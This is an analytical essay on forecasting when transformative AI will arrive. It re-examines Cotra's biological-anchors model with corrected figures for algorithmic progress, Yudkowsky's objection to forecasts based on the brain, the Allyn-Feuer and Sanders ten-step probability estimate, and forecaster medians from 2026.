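Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Alexander set out her inputs in a 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, so a model that needed 1e33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and algorithmic progress to halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of GDP.

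The hardware inputs were accurate. They implied that by 2025 a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP, so a billion dollars would buy 4e26. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released that year, took 5e26 FLOP.

The main error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her halving time means algorithms get about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Alexander's retrospective gives Epoch AI's figure as 3 times a year. Over five years, 1.3 compounds to a factor of about 4, and 3 to a factor of 243. Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

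The dates below show the effect for a requirement of 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Cotra's middle estimate for a model that gets feedback after about nine hours. They leave out learning and engineering time.

| Inputs | Effective compute in 2025 | Growth per year after that | Year it reaches 3e34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.6e27 | 2.5 | 2043 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving 3 times a year | 1e29 | 5.6 | 2032 |
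| Grok 4's compute and Epoch AI's growth rates | 1.2e29 | 10.7 | 2030 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 11 years, and correcting everything else brings it forward by only two more. This agrees with Alexander's view that one bad input caused most of the error. Cotra's actual median was later than 2043 because she also gave weight to larger computing requirements and assumed a limit on how much anyone would spend.

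However, faster algorithmic progress makes her lifetime anchor look worse. Grok 4 was trained with 1.2e29 FLOP of effective compute, about 120 times the anchor's median even with the penalty included, and it wasn't transformative. The true requirement for this kind of training is probably well above that median.

In his 2022 review, Alexander tested how much the result depended on the inputs. He assumed faster algorithmic progress and a slower fall in computing prices, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this is weak evidence that the model is robust, because his changes largely cancelled out. Together, the new rates for algorithms and prices raise Cotra's growth after 2025 only from about 2.5 to 2.7 times a year. Changing algorithmic progress by itself would have been a better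 test.

Other readers came closer to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's forecast for algorithms depended mostly on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also objected that she had used single values for algorithmic progress and computing prices instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the date was.

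John Crox's 2025 report card assesses Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Alexander, citing the report card, says the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but this overstates the effect of the growth rates. In Crox's calculation, correcting them moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from lowering the computing requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

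Crox based the lower requirement on what AI could already do instead of on the brain. He made a rough judgement that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and Crox used this to calculate how much more was needed. His more and less optimistic scenarios range from 2026 to 2035.

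### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve quickly on a simple benchmark but can't yet directly measure progress on a transformative task.

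*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the compute needed was falling by a factor of about four each year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
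|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.3 times | 4.5 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 3.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 times (1.8–5.3) | 3.0 (3.7–2.3) |
| Epoch AI, as Alexander reports it | 3 times | 2.9 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 2.6 |

The last column assumes that physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, as in Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, even a threefold disagreement about algorithmic progress changes the wait by only a year or two. The disagreement matters more when the gap is large, or if spending stops rising and most of the growth must come from better algorithms.

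The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tasks. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while many remained in frontier AI. He cites later research in which the apparent rate varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain comes from replacing older networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Small models have therefore gained much less than large ones. If so, no single annual rate applies at every scale, and multiplying compute by one number for algorithms is only an approximation.

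Estimates also depend on what counts as an algorithm. Better training data and extra training after the main run can make a model more capable without improving how efficiently it learns to predict text, so a study that measures only text prediction misses those gains. Better use of the chips seems to explain little, since large training runs have operated at roughly 30 to 55% of their chips' maximum speed since 2019.

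### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks forecasts of this sort start from the wrong quantity. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imagined versions of Moravec and others, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed given that knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of either of the others is enough to make the date worthless.

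Yudkowsky argues that the brain's FLOP/s can't fill in what is missing, because brains and machines use computation so differently. He compares this with forecasting that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. We can see that such a forecast would be silly because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. He thinks the FLOP/s comparison seems more sensible only because we know less about how either one uses computation.

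Speed is one of his examples of the difference. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about 100 successive steps into recognising a face or a word. It compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of successive steps each second, and it can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces one after another, but a brain can't speed up a long sequence by adding neurons. Some jobs that take an enormous amount of brain activity might therefore need little computation on a chip.

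The imagined Moravec answers that his estimate is unlikely to be off by more than three orders of magnitude, which is only ten years of progress in hardware. Yudkowsky replies that nothing makes the brain's figure the natural middle of the range. AGI might need much less or much more, and we have no reason to think the two equally likely. (He admits to a bad forecast of his own. As a teenager in 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for AI that improves itself beyond human control.)

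Alexander argues in his retrospective that the approach has worked better than Yudkowsky expected. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and effective compute has been a useful measure of it. Models that reason at length before answering caused a jump in 2024, but Alexander doesn't think they amount to the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. Cotra's model with corrected inputs also gives a date close to what many people now expect. Alexander allows that this may be luck, and he thinks Yudkowsky had a good reason to expect AI before 2050, which was that either deep learning would succeed early or people would have decades to find something better.

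The reply shows that effective compute was worth tracking. It can't show that the brain is a good guide to how much compute human-level AI will need, because nobody has yet built such a system and counted the FLOP. Agreement with today's forecasts is weak support, since those forecasts could also be wrong.

Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. If effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 10.7 a year from Grok 4's level, it passes Cotra's estimate for short tasks (1e31 FLOP) in 2027 and her estimate for year-long tasks (1e38 FLOP) in 2034. An error of a factor of ten million in the requirement would therefore shift the date by only seven years. A forecast based on the brain might give roughly the right date even if Yudkowsky is right that the brain is irrelevant.

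Alexander goes further and says that experience has ruled out the short-task anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the time a person needs for a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the wait for feedback during training. A model trained on short examples can learn to do long tasks, so the anchor could still be right.

### Ten probabilities and 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead list ten things that must all happen for transformative AI to arrive by 2043, and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

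| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Deliberate delay after AI causes harm doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
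| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at about human cost or less, which is why robots are on the list. An AI that replaced every programmer and scientist but couldn't do a plumber's work wouldn't count.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said that some of the steps are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities already allow for this. For example, they chose 46% for chips and power on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have chosen a much lower number. Their method is correct if every probability is properly conditional on the earlier steps, but such probabilities are hard to estimate by intuition. If an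 AI worker needs 1e15 FLOP/s instead of 1e20, it costs less to run, and supplying a given number of workers also takes 100,000 times fewer chips. Anyone who raises the third probability for this reason should therefore raise the fifth as well.

The critics also thought that some steps were unnecessary. AI that could do research might itself invent better robots, more efficient algorithms and faster ways to learn, even if it had learned to do research no faster than a person. Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of compute, so asking separately whether each is good enough is misleading. One critic asked how the slow progress of self-driving cars could be evidence that the algorithms, the hardware and the speed of learning were all inadequate, when a problem with any one of them would explain it.

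One of the paper's authors agreed that the learning step depends on when the algorithms arrive. If they existed today, 20 years would be plenty for practice, but if they arrived in 2038, only five years would remain.

The next table uses different values. It gives learning a 90% chance, because most of the learning in people's jobs doesn't seem to need decades of elapsed time. It gives the cost step 80%, because under the lower brain estimates the arithmetic was within or near the target price in 2023, though memory could still be expensive. These values are illustrative, and each row keeps the changes from the row above unless otherwise noted.

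| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Learning at 90%, nothing else changed | 0.9% |
| Cost at 80%, nothing else changed | 2.0% |
| Both | 4.5% |
| Chips and power at 90% as well | 8.8% |
| No need for robots | 15% |
| Algorithms at 90% | 22% |

Changing the cost step has more than twice the effect of changing the learning step, so the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s does more to lower the total to 0.4% than the long childhood does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. Two changes get almost halfway to 10%, and the third follows from the second. But the total can't exceed 38% however good the technology is, because 38% is the product of their probabilities for the last five steps. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2043 therefore also has to reject some of their numbers for regulation and war.

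### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
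| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school maths test, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, answers expert questions and solves programming problems | October 2032 |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The other two rows show the July 2026 forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

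When Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in 2022, the median Metaculus forecast was 2052, the same as hers. A survey of AI researchers had given 2062, and four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. Alexander wondered whether this agreement meant that the forecasters had found the truth. The Metaculus median has since shifted by about 20 years, which suggests that it didn't. Some of those forecasters may have read Cotra's report, and people who shared her assumptions about progress would have made the same mistake.

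These questions define their targets by what a system can do, regardless of how much computation it uses or how it learned, and none of them mentions the brain. Respondents can use any method, so some may start from a brain estimate, but the published medians don't depend on one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its estimates largely on the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would begin seriously improving itself once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. Going from one working day to three weeks of work takes about four doublings, and reaching three months takes about six. On that trend, AI would reach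 this range 16 to 27 months after it could reliably do a day's work. This milestone is the start of rapid self-improvement, so it comes earlier than the AGI of the other forecasts. Alexander also warns that success on test tasks may not carry over neatly to real jobs.
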